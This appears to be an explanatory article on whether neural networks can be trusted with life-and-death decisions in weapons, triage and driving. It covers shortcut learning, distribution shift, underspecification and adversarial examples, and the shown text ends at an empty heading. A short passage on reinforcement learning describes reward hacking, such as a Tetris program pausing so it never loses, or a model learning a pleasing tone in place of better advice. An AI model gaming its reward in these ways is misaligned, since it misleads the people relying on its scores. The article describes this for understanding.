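# Can machines make life-and-death judgements? The limits of neural network learning and the nature of mind

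## What does it mean to say that a machine cannot judge?

Machine judgement is a decision by a computer system that would require judgement if a person made it, such as whether to fire on someone, which of two patients to treat first, or whether to swerve. The term applies whether or not the system really judges anything. Computer scientists and philosophers have disagreed since at least the 1970s about whether software should make such decisions. Most of the systems now in dispute are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers that engineers tune using examples instead of writing out rules.

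On 13 November 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said that a machine "must never have the power to decide whether a human being survives or ...". His statement was about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. ABC Color's *ONU y Cruz Roja piden un tratado* (2026) reported it alongside a similar appeal from the president of the Red Cross, both timed for a conference of governments in Geneva the following week. In the English text that Common Dreams printed, Türk argued that machines "cannot understand the value of human life", cannot assess context as a person would and cannot make the difficult judgements in international law, and that nobody can hold an object to account for the harm it does.

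These are four claims, and different evidence bears on each. Whether a machine can assess context is at least partly a matter of performance. Testers can show a system a thousand street scenes and count how often it mistakes a man's spade for a rifle. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, makes roughly this claim in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), where she worries that weapons "based on the technology we are seeing" will miss the signals that separate a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or wants to give up. Better technology could resolve that worry. She also doubts that machines understand such signals as a human does, which is a slightly different complaint, since a system might classify soldiers correctly by a method quite unlike a person's.

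Counting a machine's errors could not settle whether it understands the value of human life. On Türk's view, a weapon that had never hit a civilian might still not understand why that mattered. Counting errors might settle part of the claim about legal judgement. The law of war requires a soldier to recognise things, such as whether a man is armed, and also to weigh them, such as whether destroying a bridge is worth the deaths it would cause. A machine might be able to recognise such things long before anyone agreed that it could weigh them.

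Accountability depends on what people can do to one another after a harm. Nobody can punish a drone, however accurate it is. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine's decision causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. A state could close part of the gap by law, for instance by making a commander responsible for whatever the weapon does, though this might be unfair to the commander.

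Officials tend to combine these claims, which can be told apart mainly by how long each official expects the objection to last. Haines spoke of the technology she sees now. Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs told reporters in August that some decisions "must forever remain with the human being", above all the decision to take a life, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Improving a targeting system would not answer a permanent objection of this kind.

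### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum made the more permanent objection in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. A computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he had written the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and was troubled by how readily people treated it as human. His book separated deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's summary, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is a computational activity that someone could eventually program, while choosing comes from judgement, which includes emotions and other non-mathematical factors. For example, sending the nearest free ambulance is deciding, while agreeing to switch off a parent's ventilator is choosing. Weizenbaum concluded that computers should never make important decisions, because they will always lack compassion and wisdom.

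Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) notes that Weizenbaum was willing to grant that a robot might develop some sense of itself, and even to consider it "a kind of animal". His objection therefore did not rest on computers being stupid. A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *What computers shouldn't do*, lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among the things he wanted to keep from them. The slide adds a second reason, that large AI programs are incomprehensible, and gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone may know how Deep Blue works without knowing the reason for a particular move. Weizenbaum had already connected that opacity with responsibility in 1972. In a passage that *The Limits of Computation* quotes, he wrote that "no human is any longer responsible" for the machine's output, which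 leaves nobody any basis for challenging it. He thus anticipated much of Türk's statement by half a century, though he was writing about programs that had little in common with a modern neural network.

The philosopher James Moor gave an early reply in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), starting with people who deny that computers decide anything at all. In a narrow sense, Moor wrote, making a decision is just arriving at a course of action, as when someone picks a card. In a broad sense, it includes finding out what the options are, comparing them, and selecting one on that basis. Sceptics hold that computers decide only as a tossed coin does. Moor's counterexample was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which decided in the broad sense. It looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a weighted sum of features of the board. Over many games, some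 against itself, it changed the weights so that the scores predicted winning better, and it went on to beat a human champion. Moor also did not think that deciding has to be conscious, since people make complex driving decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

He also separated the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power. Türk's headline sentence is about power, so a government could accept it and still believe that machines will one day have the ability.

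The checkers example is weaker evidence against Weizenbaum than it seems, because he granted that computers decide. Samuel's program never considered whether winning was worth anything. In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Jacob Sparks reserves the term "moral judgement" for the capacity to step back from any goal, including one's own, and ask whether it would be good to pursue it. He observes that people who work on machine ethics often use the term more broadly, for any output that matters morally, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or a turn of the steering wheel. Asking whether machines can make judgements of that broader sort is asking whether people can trust them with the task. A system that follows a moral theory to the letter does not make moral judgements in Sparks's sense, however well it behaves, and neither does one that predicts which verdicts people would give.

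### Two arguments

The objections to machine judgement, apart from accountability, reduce fairly well to two arguments. The argument from learning runs as follows.

1. Life-and-death decisions often concern cases unlike any seen before, so whatever makes them has to be reliable in unfamiliar cases.
2. Neural networks are not reliable in unfamiliar cases.
3. So people should not trust neural networks with life-and-death decisions yet.

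The argument from mind has a different shape.

1. Judging requires some property X.
2. Machines lack X.
3. So no machine output is a judgement, however accurate it is.

Writers differ on what X is. Some say it is phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences that feel like something to whoever has them. Others say it is understanding, caring what happens, or Sparks's capacity to stand back from a goal. For the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, it is a commitment to the world that one's thoughts are about. Each version of the argument is only as good as the case for its particular X, so the versions have to be judged separately.

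Suppose a hospital system tried a triage network for five years, through an epidemic and a flood, and found that it did at least as well as experienced nurses on patients very different from those in its training data. The second premise of the argument from learning would then be false of that network, and anyone who still objected would need another reason. The trial would not affect the argument from mind, whose conclusion already allows that the machine may be accurate. An opponent of that argument has to show either that judging does not need X or that machines have X.

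Engineers might, however, be able to build some candidates for X. Sparks thinks that present methods do not produce reflective distance, but sees no reason to believe that it is impossible. An engineer who built X would refute the premise that machines lack it, but would do so by adding a capacity rather than by lowering an error rate. If X is consciousness, there is no agreed test for whether the engineer had succeeded.

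Moor would have rejected the first step of the argument from mind. He thought that how well computers decide compared with people was an empirical question, still open in 1979 for most kinds of decision. He thought it usually unhelpful to ask whether a machine decides on the same basis as a human being, because the answer depends on how that basis is described. The checkers program, for example, looks ahead as a human player does but scores positions differently. He asked instead whether the basis could reliably produce a reasonable level of performance, and he counted giving reasons, where they were relevant, as part of that performance.

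Both arguments also establish less than their users usually want. The argument from mind concludes what a machine's output is, which does not by itself establish what anyone should do. Smoke alarms do not judge, for example, but nobody proposes replacing them with people. To support Türk's prohibition, the argument also needs the premise that only a judgement may settle whether someone lives or dies. One defence of this premise is that people owe anyone they might kill the consideration of a being that understands what killing is. Many readers will find this defence compelling for a drone strike but rather odd for an automatic brake, so the premise probably has to be argued separately for each use.

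The argument from learning includes no standard for what counts as "reliable". Frightened soldiers and exhausted nurses also do badly in unfamiliar cases. Moor similarly argued that the limits logic places on computers seem to apply to people too, so the useful question is how the two compare. If people are the standard, the argument needs reliability figures for both machines and people, and those for people are often harder to get.

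Keeping these arguments separate helps people avoid talking past one another. A drone's misidentification of a target is evidence about its accuracy, so a campaigner who cites it as proof that machines cannot value life is supporting a different claim. A manufacturer who answers an objection about dignity with a table of error rates makes the same mistake.

### Weapons, triage and driving

Most of the practical dispute concerns three settings, one of which is weapons. Human Rights Watch (2025) describes weapons whose software combines input from cameras, radar signatures, heat shapes and other data, identifies a target, and fires without an operator's approval. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), points out that the person who launches such a weapon will probably not know who or what it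 will strike. The ICRC says these weapons already exist, but WGCU reports experts who think weapons that choose and kill on their own are still some months away, and it describes the AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine and Gaza as still under remote human control. Much of the disagreement is over definitions. The ICRC counts any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, which can include a battery that shoots down incoming rockets as well as a drone that hunts people.

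Two rules of the law of war matter most here. Distinction requires a force to attack only combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A related rule protects people who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight). It covers people who have been captured, who clearly show an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

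Distinction takes more than the kind of sorting that neural networks do well, because a person's status depends on conduct as well as appearance. A civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting, and a uniformed soldier gains it by surrendering. Proportionality is even less like sorting. The law gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against a bridge, and it judges an attack by what the commander could reasonably have expected beforehand, whatever happened afterwards. Türk made a parallel argument about police work. In the fuller text reported in Blick's *Volker Türk*, he said that machines cannot keep assessing in context whether force is necessary and whether milder means are available, and he concluded that any use of force by them would be unlawful.

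Medical triage means sorting patients by urgency when staff cannot treat everyone at once. In an emergency department, this usually means seeing a patient with chest pain before one with a sprained ankle. After a disaster, it can mean passing over someone who will almost certainly die to reach someone who might survive. Driving requires small decisions almost continuously, few of which anyone would call moral. Most of the danger comes from misidentifying what is on the road.

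The settings also differ in how people would discover a bad decision. Moor distinguishes decisions under clear standards, such as which horse to back, from decisions under fuzzy standards, such as what grade to give an essay. Under clear standards, the track record is nearly all the evidence anyone needs. As standards get fuzzier, the track record becomes weaker evidence, and people have to rely more on the reasons given for each decision. Driving is close to the clear end, since investigators can count collisions even when they dispute the blame. In triage, they can see that a patient died in the waiting room, but not what would have happened if the nurse had called that patient first. Targeting has the fuzziest standards of the three. Nobody may go back to establish who the dead were, and two honest commanders who know every fact can still disagree about proportionality.

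Moor's own example of a machine working under fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections, often before the laboratory had identified the bacteria. It held more than 200 rules, each a set of conditions with a conclusion attached. The program prompted doctors for test results, allergies and the site of the infection, then recommended a treatment. On request it displayed how it had reached the recommendation, which a neural network cannot do in the same way because it has no such list of rules. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found MYCIN's recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. The experts disagreed among themselves about some therapies, so the displayed reasons gave doctors a way to check a recommendation that the percentage did not.

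### How a neural network learns

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. For triage, the inputs might be a patient's pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and age, and the output the probability that the patient will need intensive care within a day. Layers of simple units compute the output from the inputs. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that just replaces negative sums with zero. Without that last step, any stack of layers would amount to a single weighted sum. Samuel's program adjusted the weights in one such sum, whereas a large network today has billions of weights.

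The weights start out random, so the outputs are useless. To train the network, engineers collect past cases with known outcomes and choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. A common loss for probabilities is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the network gave to what happened. The loss is about 0.11 if the network gave it 0.9 and about 2.3 if it gave it 0.1, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

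Training then lowers the loss by gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out how much the loss would change if that weight rose very slightly. This slope is the weight's gradient. It then moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

A toy network with one weight, *w*, multiplies its input by *w*, and its loss is the square of the error. The input is 2, the right answer is 6, and *w* starts at 1, so the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The gradient is −16, so a step size of 0.05 raises the weight to 1.8 and the output to 3.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. A second step takes the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. Further steps bring the weight closer to 3, where the loss is zero. Real training does this for every weight at once, on batches of examples, over a very large number of steps. Nothing in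 the procedure refers to patients or to why anyone wants them to live. Two settings of the weights that give the same loss on the training examples count as equally good in gradient descent, whatever they would do on other inputs.

A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, is first trained the same way, on text. Engineers split a vast collection of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the network to give a high probability to the token that comes next, with the same −ln(*p*) as the loss. The resulting model continues text plausibly but is not yet much use for answering questions. So engineers train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model produces several answers, people or automated graders score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.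 For tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming, the score can come from checking the answer. Moral questions usually have no such check, so the score reflects what the raters found acceptable, or someone's instructions that a grading program was built to follow.

A low loss on the training data proves little, because a big enough network can memorise its examples. Engineers therefore set some cases aside before training and measure the finished network on this test data. The aim is generalisation, which means performing well on cases that were not in the training data, and a high test score is real evidence of it. If a network gets 95% of 10,000 randomly chosen test cases right, its true accuracy is very likely within about half a percentage point of that figure.

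But "true accuracy" here means accuracy on cases from the same source as the test. Engineers normally split one collection at random into training and test data, so the two resemble each other even in ways that nobody has noticed. When the cases in use differ from the training cases, which is called distribution shift, the calculation no longer applies. Suppose the triage network moves to a hospital where a fifth of the patients are of a kind absent from the original data, and it gets only half of those right. Its overall accuracy falls from 95% to 86%. The hospital could not have predicted this from the 10,000 test results, because none of them came from such a patient. A larger test set from the old hospital would only narrow the margin of error around 95%, which is the wrong figure for the new one. The same problem arises with Haines's soldier, because a perfect score on film of men surrendering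 with raised hands doesn't measure how well a network would classify a man who waves a shirt from a trench.

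## How can a network score well and still learn the wrong thing?

Gradient descent lowers the loss by whatever means the training data allow. If the cows in a set of photographs nearly always stand on grass, a network can label most of the photographs correctly by detecting grass, and it may then miss a cow on a beach. The grass is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the world at large. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects many published examples, including a network that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

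They also trained a network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when they moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: one based on shape, one on position, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures favoured shape over position, although people assume the task is about shape.

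### Soldiers and vehicles

Suppose engineers train a network to tell combatants from civilians with 1,000 images, 500 of each. In these images, 95% of the combatants stand beside a military vehicle, and so do 5% of the civilians. The engineers want the network to classify people by what they are carrying and doing. This intended cue is 90% accurate, because some rifles are out of sight and some farmers carry long tools. The rule "vehicle means combatant" correctly classifies 475 combatants and 475 civilians, so it is 95% accurate. The vehicle rule is more accurate than the intended cue on the training images, and it will also be more accurate on any test images that the engineers set aside from the same collection.

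An army then uses the network in a town where 60% of both groups stand beside military vehicles, perhaps because the main street runs past a depot. The vehicle rule now classifies 60% of combatants correctly but only 40% of civilians, marking 300 of every 500 civilians as combatants. Its accuracy falls to 50%, no better than chance, while the intended cue is still right 90% of the time.

A network that used only the vehicle, with 95% confidence, would have an average loss of about 0.20, against 0.33 for one that used only the intended cue, the rifle, with 90% confidence. Training favours learning both cues, because using both lowers the loss to about 0.12, if they go wrong independently of each other within each group. But about 70 people in the training images stand beside a vehicle but look harmless by the intended cue, and 68% of them are combatants. A network that weighed the two cues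 perfectly would therefore still label an unarmed farmer beside a truck as a combatant. It would make the same decision as the vehicle rule in every case, even though it could detect rifles. Gradient descent has worked as it should, and the fault is in the images, which do not resemble the town.

Real networks often fall short of this ideal one, because they learn some features much earlier than others. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks to sort handwritten digits into low and high, using images in which the digit's colour served as a shortcut. The networks learned to use the colour almost at once, and only later came to rely mainly on the digit itself. Training on smaller batches of examples weakened the dependence on colour, while adding random noise to the images strengthened it. Their theory of why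 this happens assumes that separate parts of the network handle the shortcut and the intended feature, which is a considerable simplification.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) describe a simpler mechanism in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. Once a network uses a shortcut to classify most of its examples correctly and confidently, the loss on those examples is close to zero, and so are their gradients. In the vehicle example, the 950 images that fit the rule would almost stop affecting the weights. The 50 exceptions would still have large gradients, but a big network can memorise 50 images without learning any rule that covers them. The researchers measured these gradients in a network that classified online comments as toxic or harmless. The gradients from comments that fitted the shortcut soon vanished, while those from the exceptions started high and eventually decayed too.

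### Asthma and chest X-rays

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the systems learned readable rules, including one that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the project in 2015, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* explains that the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they were less likely to die than the average pneumonia patient. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that had lowered their risk.

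Neural networks were the project's most accurate models. On one set of patients they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method based on a weighted sum. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. But the researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients. Nobody could read the networks' weights to check for the asthma rule, but the researchers were sure the networks had learned it because the rule-based system had. They knew several ways to correct for asthma, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma rule, but they could see its weight on asthma and change it. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 of the patients, it too rated asthma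 as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain.

An accuracy test on the project's own records could not have exposed the asthma rule, because the rule was correct on those records. Whether it counts as a mistake depends on how the model is used. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) described the model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone used it for treatment decisions. An insurer needs to predict what will happen to patients who receive the usual care, but a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to predict what will happen to them without it.

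Networks can also learn where a patient was treated. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

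Much of the higher figure probably came from telling the two hospitals apart. A separate network identified the source hospital in more than 99.9% of images. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, gives an AUC of 0.861. Within either hospital, where this ranking is useless, the jointly trained network scored only 0.805 and 0.733. Zech and colleagues then built artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, varying only the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals. When one hospital had about ten times the other's rate, the network scored higher on pooled images from both hospitals but not on images from Indiana. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 0.815 is rather uncertain, and the researchers could not rule out other differences between the hospitals.

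These models are old, but distribution shift also affects newer X-ray networks, and it can occur within one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) reported that a network for recognising COVID-19 had an AUC of 0.76 on test patients from its original collection, which ended in February 2021, but 0.67 on a second collection, which ran on to January 2022. This fall does not establish that the network used a shortcut, since the disease and the patients both changed during the pandemic.

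### Networks with equal scores

In the vehicle example, training was bound to favour the shortcut because it scored higher than the intended cue. If both cues were right 95% of the time, a network that used the vehicle would get the same test score as one that used the rifle, and chance might decide which one the engineers got. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many networks that score equally well on test data from the original source. These networks may behave quite differently elsewhere. The paper treats this as a separate problem from a mismatch between the training data and the world, because a mismatch alone should make identically trained networks fail in the same way.

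To look for it, they trained 50 image classifiers on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. The networks averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, the average fell to 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary images was almost no help in predicting its score on the pixelated ones. A typical pair of networks disagreed on about half of the photographs showing everyday objects in unusual settings, compared with about a quarter of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

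D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in a medical system that detects eye disease in diabetics from photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. The versions scored similarly on the standard test, but their scores varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training. Two of them gave probabilities that matched the true rate of disease almost equally well on each of the four familiar cameras, but not on the fifth. A clinic with the fifth camera could not have used the standard test score to choose between them.

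If some of the networks with equal scores handle new conditions well, engineers may be able to find them by testing on cases chosen for the purpose, though they have to know which conditions to test. D'Amour and colleagues think that choosing a network this way need not reduce ordinary accuracy.

### What has helped

More varied data would help in the vehicle example, but more data of the same kind would not. With 100,000 images in the same proportions, the vehicle rule would still be 95% accurate. If the engineers instead added 1,000 images from the town, half of them of civilians, the vehicle rule would be right on 72.5% of the enlarged set and the intended cue on 90%. A network that weighed both correctly would then follow the intended cue whenever the two conflicted.

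Large collections tend to be more varied, and networks trained on them do perform better on altered images. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their experiment with 30 versions of a larger network that had first trained on 300 million images, and average accuracy on the pixelated images rose from 19.7% to 55.5%. But the versions still differed from one another, and their accuracy varied about twenty times as much on images with the contrast turned down as on ordinary ones. Geirhos and colleagues noted the same year that very large datasets still contain many shortcuts, because the shortcuts reflect real patterns in the world. For example, most cows are photographed in fields, and taking more photographs doesn't change that.

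In group-robust training, engineers divide the examples into groups, such as civilians beside vehicles and civilians elsewhere, and train the network to lower the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. The vehicle rule gets all 25 civilians beside vehicles wrong, so a network trained this way would need another cue. The method requires someone to notice the shortcut and label the images accordingly. Some variants guess which examples go against a shortcut without using labels, for instance by training one network and giving extra weight to the examples it got wrong.

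Li, Kumar and Pathak tried a different approach, the generative classifier. A standard classifier estimates the probability of each label given the image. A generative classifier learns what images with each label look like, then finds the label that would make a new image most likely. It has to learn more than the vehicle, because its loss also depends on how well it models the rest of the picture. They compared it with standard training and with three corrective methods on five benchmarks. The first three columns of figures below show percentage accuracy on the hardest group or on data from a new place or time, and the last shows percentage accuracy on ordinary test data.

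| Benchmark | Standard | Best corrective method | Generative | Ordinary accuracy, standard → generative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds (birds on mismatched backgrounds) | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 | 88.8 → 96.8 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 | 92.4 → 91.2 |
| Camelyon (tissue slides from a new hospital) | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 | 95.2 → 98.3 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 | 51.1 → 62.8 |
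| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 | 90.6 → 79.8 |

The method improved results greatly on Waterbirds, where enlarging the standard network brought no comparable gain. On CelebA it barely beat the best rival, and on CivilComments it lost more than ten points of ordinary accuracy. The researchers call the computation needed to run it "impractically high" at present. They also ran the corrective methods without group labels, which was reasonable because engineers seldom know the shortcut in advance. The comparison therefore leaves out group-robust training with those labels, which is when it works best.

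A generative classifier would not fix the vehicle example either. In simulations, Li, Kumar and Pathak found that the method relies on whichever feature matches the label most consistently, and that it lost its advantage when they made the intended feature noisier. In our example the vehicle matches the label 95% of the time and the intended cue 90%, so the classifier would rely on the vehicle.

A repair that works for every network may not exist. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained some layers of image networks on data with a planted shortcut and the other layers on clean data, to measure how much each layer contributed to the errors. No single part was responsible in the four designs they studied, so an engineer has no one place from which to remove a shortcut. The early layers mostly took in the shortcut and the later ones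 mostly lost the intended feature, but the pattern varied with the dataset and the design of the network.

### Robots and language models

Shortcuts remain a serious problem in robotics. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) examines large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In a simulated kitchen task, one network succeeded in 82% of attempts under its training conditions, but only 22% when the researchers scattered a few irrelevant objects on the table. When a real robot arm assembled a drawer, its success rate fell from 73% to 30% if spare furniture parts lay nearby.

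When the researchers trained the same network with an added penalty for attending to irrelevant parts of the image, its success among the clutter rose to 59% in the kitchen and 67% with the drawer. This suggests that much of the original fall came from the visual cues the network used, rather than from the clutter getting in the arm's way. The remedy requires people to mark which parts of many training videos matter, and the researchers expect that it may fail when relevance is ambiguous, as it often is in targeting. Whether a truck is good evidence about the man beside it can change from one street to the next.

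The evidence about current language models is thinner. Geirhos and colleagues describe how BERT, a language model from 2018, did better than chance on a test of argument largely by detecting the word "not", and fell to chance when researchers removed such cues. Li, Gai and Zhang write that today's language models still exploit shortcuts despite their greater scale, but they cite a 2024 study rather than testing the models themselves, and language models have changed a great deal since then. Reinforcement learning, used later in training, can also teach models shortcuts because it rewards whatever raises the score. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that learned to pause Tetris so that it could never lose. If the people rating a model's moral advice tend to like a thoughtful tone, the model could learn the tone without learning to give better advice.

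### Surrendering soldiers and unusual patients

A surrendering soldier is a difficult case partly because he is rare. Suppose one in 1,000 uniformed soldiers in the test images is surrendering. A network that treated every uniformed soldier as a legitimate target would be 99.9% accurate, but it would be wrong about every surrendering soldier, whom the law protects. Testers who think of this can collect images of surrender and report the score on them separately. They would need many kinds of surrender, and staged images could introduce new shortcuts. If most of the surrender images came from exercises, the network might learn to recognise the training ground rather than the surrender.

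A network may endanger patients whom any doctor would recognise as needing care. Caruana and colleagues suggest pregnant women as a possible example. If doctors treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively and few of them die, a network could learn that pregnancy lowers the risk of death and recommend sending these patients home. A hospital could not find this error by checking predictions against old records, for the same reason as with asthma, so someone would have to suspect it or be able to read the model.

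Both examples support the premise that neural networks are unreliable in unfamiliar cases, but only as a default assumption that evidence could overturn. A high test score is not enough to overturn it, though a good record on cases where the likely shortcuts fail would be some evidence against it.

People and other animals use shortcuts too. A frightened soldier may well take a man beside an army truck for a combatant. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a student who learns a history book by rote can do better in a multiple-choice exam than one who understands it. They also describe rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were actually smelling the paint. But Geirhos and colleagues thought that people do better than networks when a shortcut fails. People recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings, but are much less affected than networks when those surroundings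 are missing. This comparison is based on the image networks of 2020, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

Soldiers and networks differ in two other ways that would matter even if their error rates were equal. An army truck will mislead only some soldiers, but a thousand drones with the same weights will all make the same mistake about the same man. An officer can also tell soldiers, as soon as they arrive in a town, to ignore the trucks on the main street. A network that only sorts images can't use that information until someone retrains it, though a system built on a language model might be able to.

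## Can a network be made reliable enough, and can anyone show that it is?

An enemy who learned to fool one drone could fool every other drone with the same weights. One way to fool a network is with an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly to make the network get it wrong, although a person would not. Researchers have studied adversarial examples for more than a decade.

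### Many small changes

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that this can happen even to a plain weighted sum. Suppose a classifier takes the brightness of each of 100,000 pixels, from 0 to 1, and multiplies it by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. It then adds up the results and converts the total into the probability that the person in the picture is a combatant. A total of −2 gives about 12%, 0 gives 50%, and 2 gives about 88%.

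A picture of a farmer has a total of −2. Someone then brightens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.004 and darkens every other pixel by the same amount. This is about one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary digital image, too little for anyone to notice. Each change raises the total by only 0.00004, but all 100,000 changes push it the same way. The total rises by 4, and the classifier now gives the farmer an 88% chance of being a combatant. In general:

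change in total = size of each pixel change × average size of a weight × number of pixels

Random noise of the same strength would raise the total at some pixels and lower it at others, typically changing it by about 0.01 overall. Testers who tried the classifier on noisy pictures would therefore find nothing wrong.

Deep networks are more complicated than a single sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the same arithmetic applies to them because engineers choose units that behave almost linearly to make training easier. They altered images of handwritten digits in this way, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range. People could see the changes but could still read the digits. A simple classifier's error rate in telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

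*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this linear explanation. Many networks behave exactly like one weighted sum within a small region of possible inputs, and like a different sum in the next region. The linear explanation assumes that the original picture and the altered one lie in the same region. In the test they lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews several rival explanations, including one that says networks rely on features that do predict the label but that tiny changes can destroy. That would make adversarial examples similar to shortcuts. The arithmetic is therefore exact for a weighted sum, but it probably explains only part of what happens in a deep network.

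### What protection costs

The main defence is adversarial training, in which engineers alter training images in the most damaging way they can find and train the network to label those correctly too. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to reduce the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Accuracy on unaltered digits also improved slightly.

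Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. The thirty that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes averaged 73.1% on unaltered pictures, 8.5 percentage points below ordinary networks of the same design. When an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255, the thirty averaged 46.7%. The most robust of them scored 78.8% on unaltered pictures and 62.1% under attack. Across the paper's four benchmark settings, the average loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points, although about half of the comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the same one. The robust photograph classifiers of 2024 were much more accurate than those of 2019. The list includes none from after 2024, so it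 may overstate the present loss.

A hospital that doesn't expect anyone to tamper with its X-rays could reasonably prefer the ordinary network. An army's enemy has a strong motive to tamper with the network's inputs, so the army would have to accept either more ordinary mistakes or a greater risk of being deceived.

Networks also become harder to fool as they grow. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image networks on visible alterations, such as coloured geometric patterns laid over a picture. The alterations' success rate fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in network size, and by about 3 points for each tenfold increase in the number of training images. Networks trained on more data also tended to be larger, so the two effects are hard to separate.

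Six volunteers who sorted some of these pictures into ten classes were right more than 93% of the time, even with the heaviest pattern. Most of the networks tested on the same task often did much worse than the volunteers, even with the lightest pattern. One exception was a network trained on such patterns. But this training helped with patterns of a new shape and not with new colours, so it protected the network mainly against what the engineers had thought of. Six people is a very small sample, though the gap was large.

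### Pictures that divide the networks

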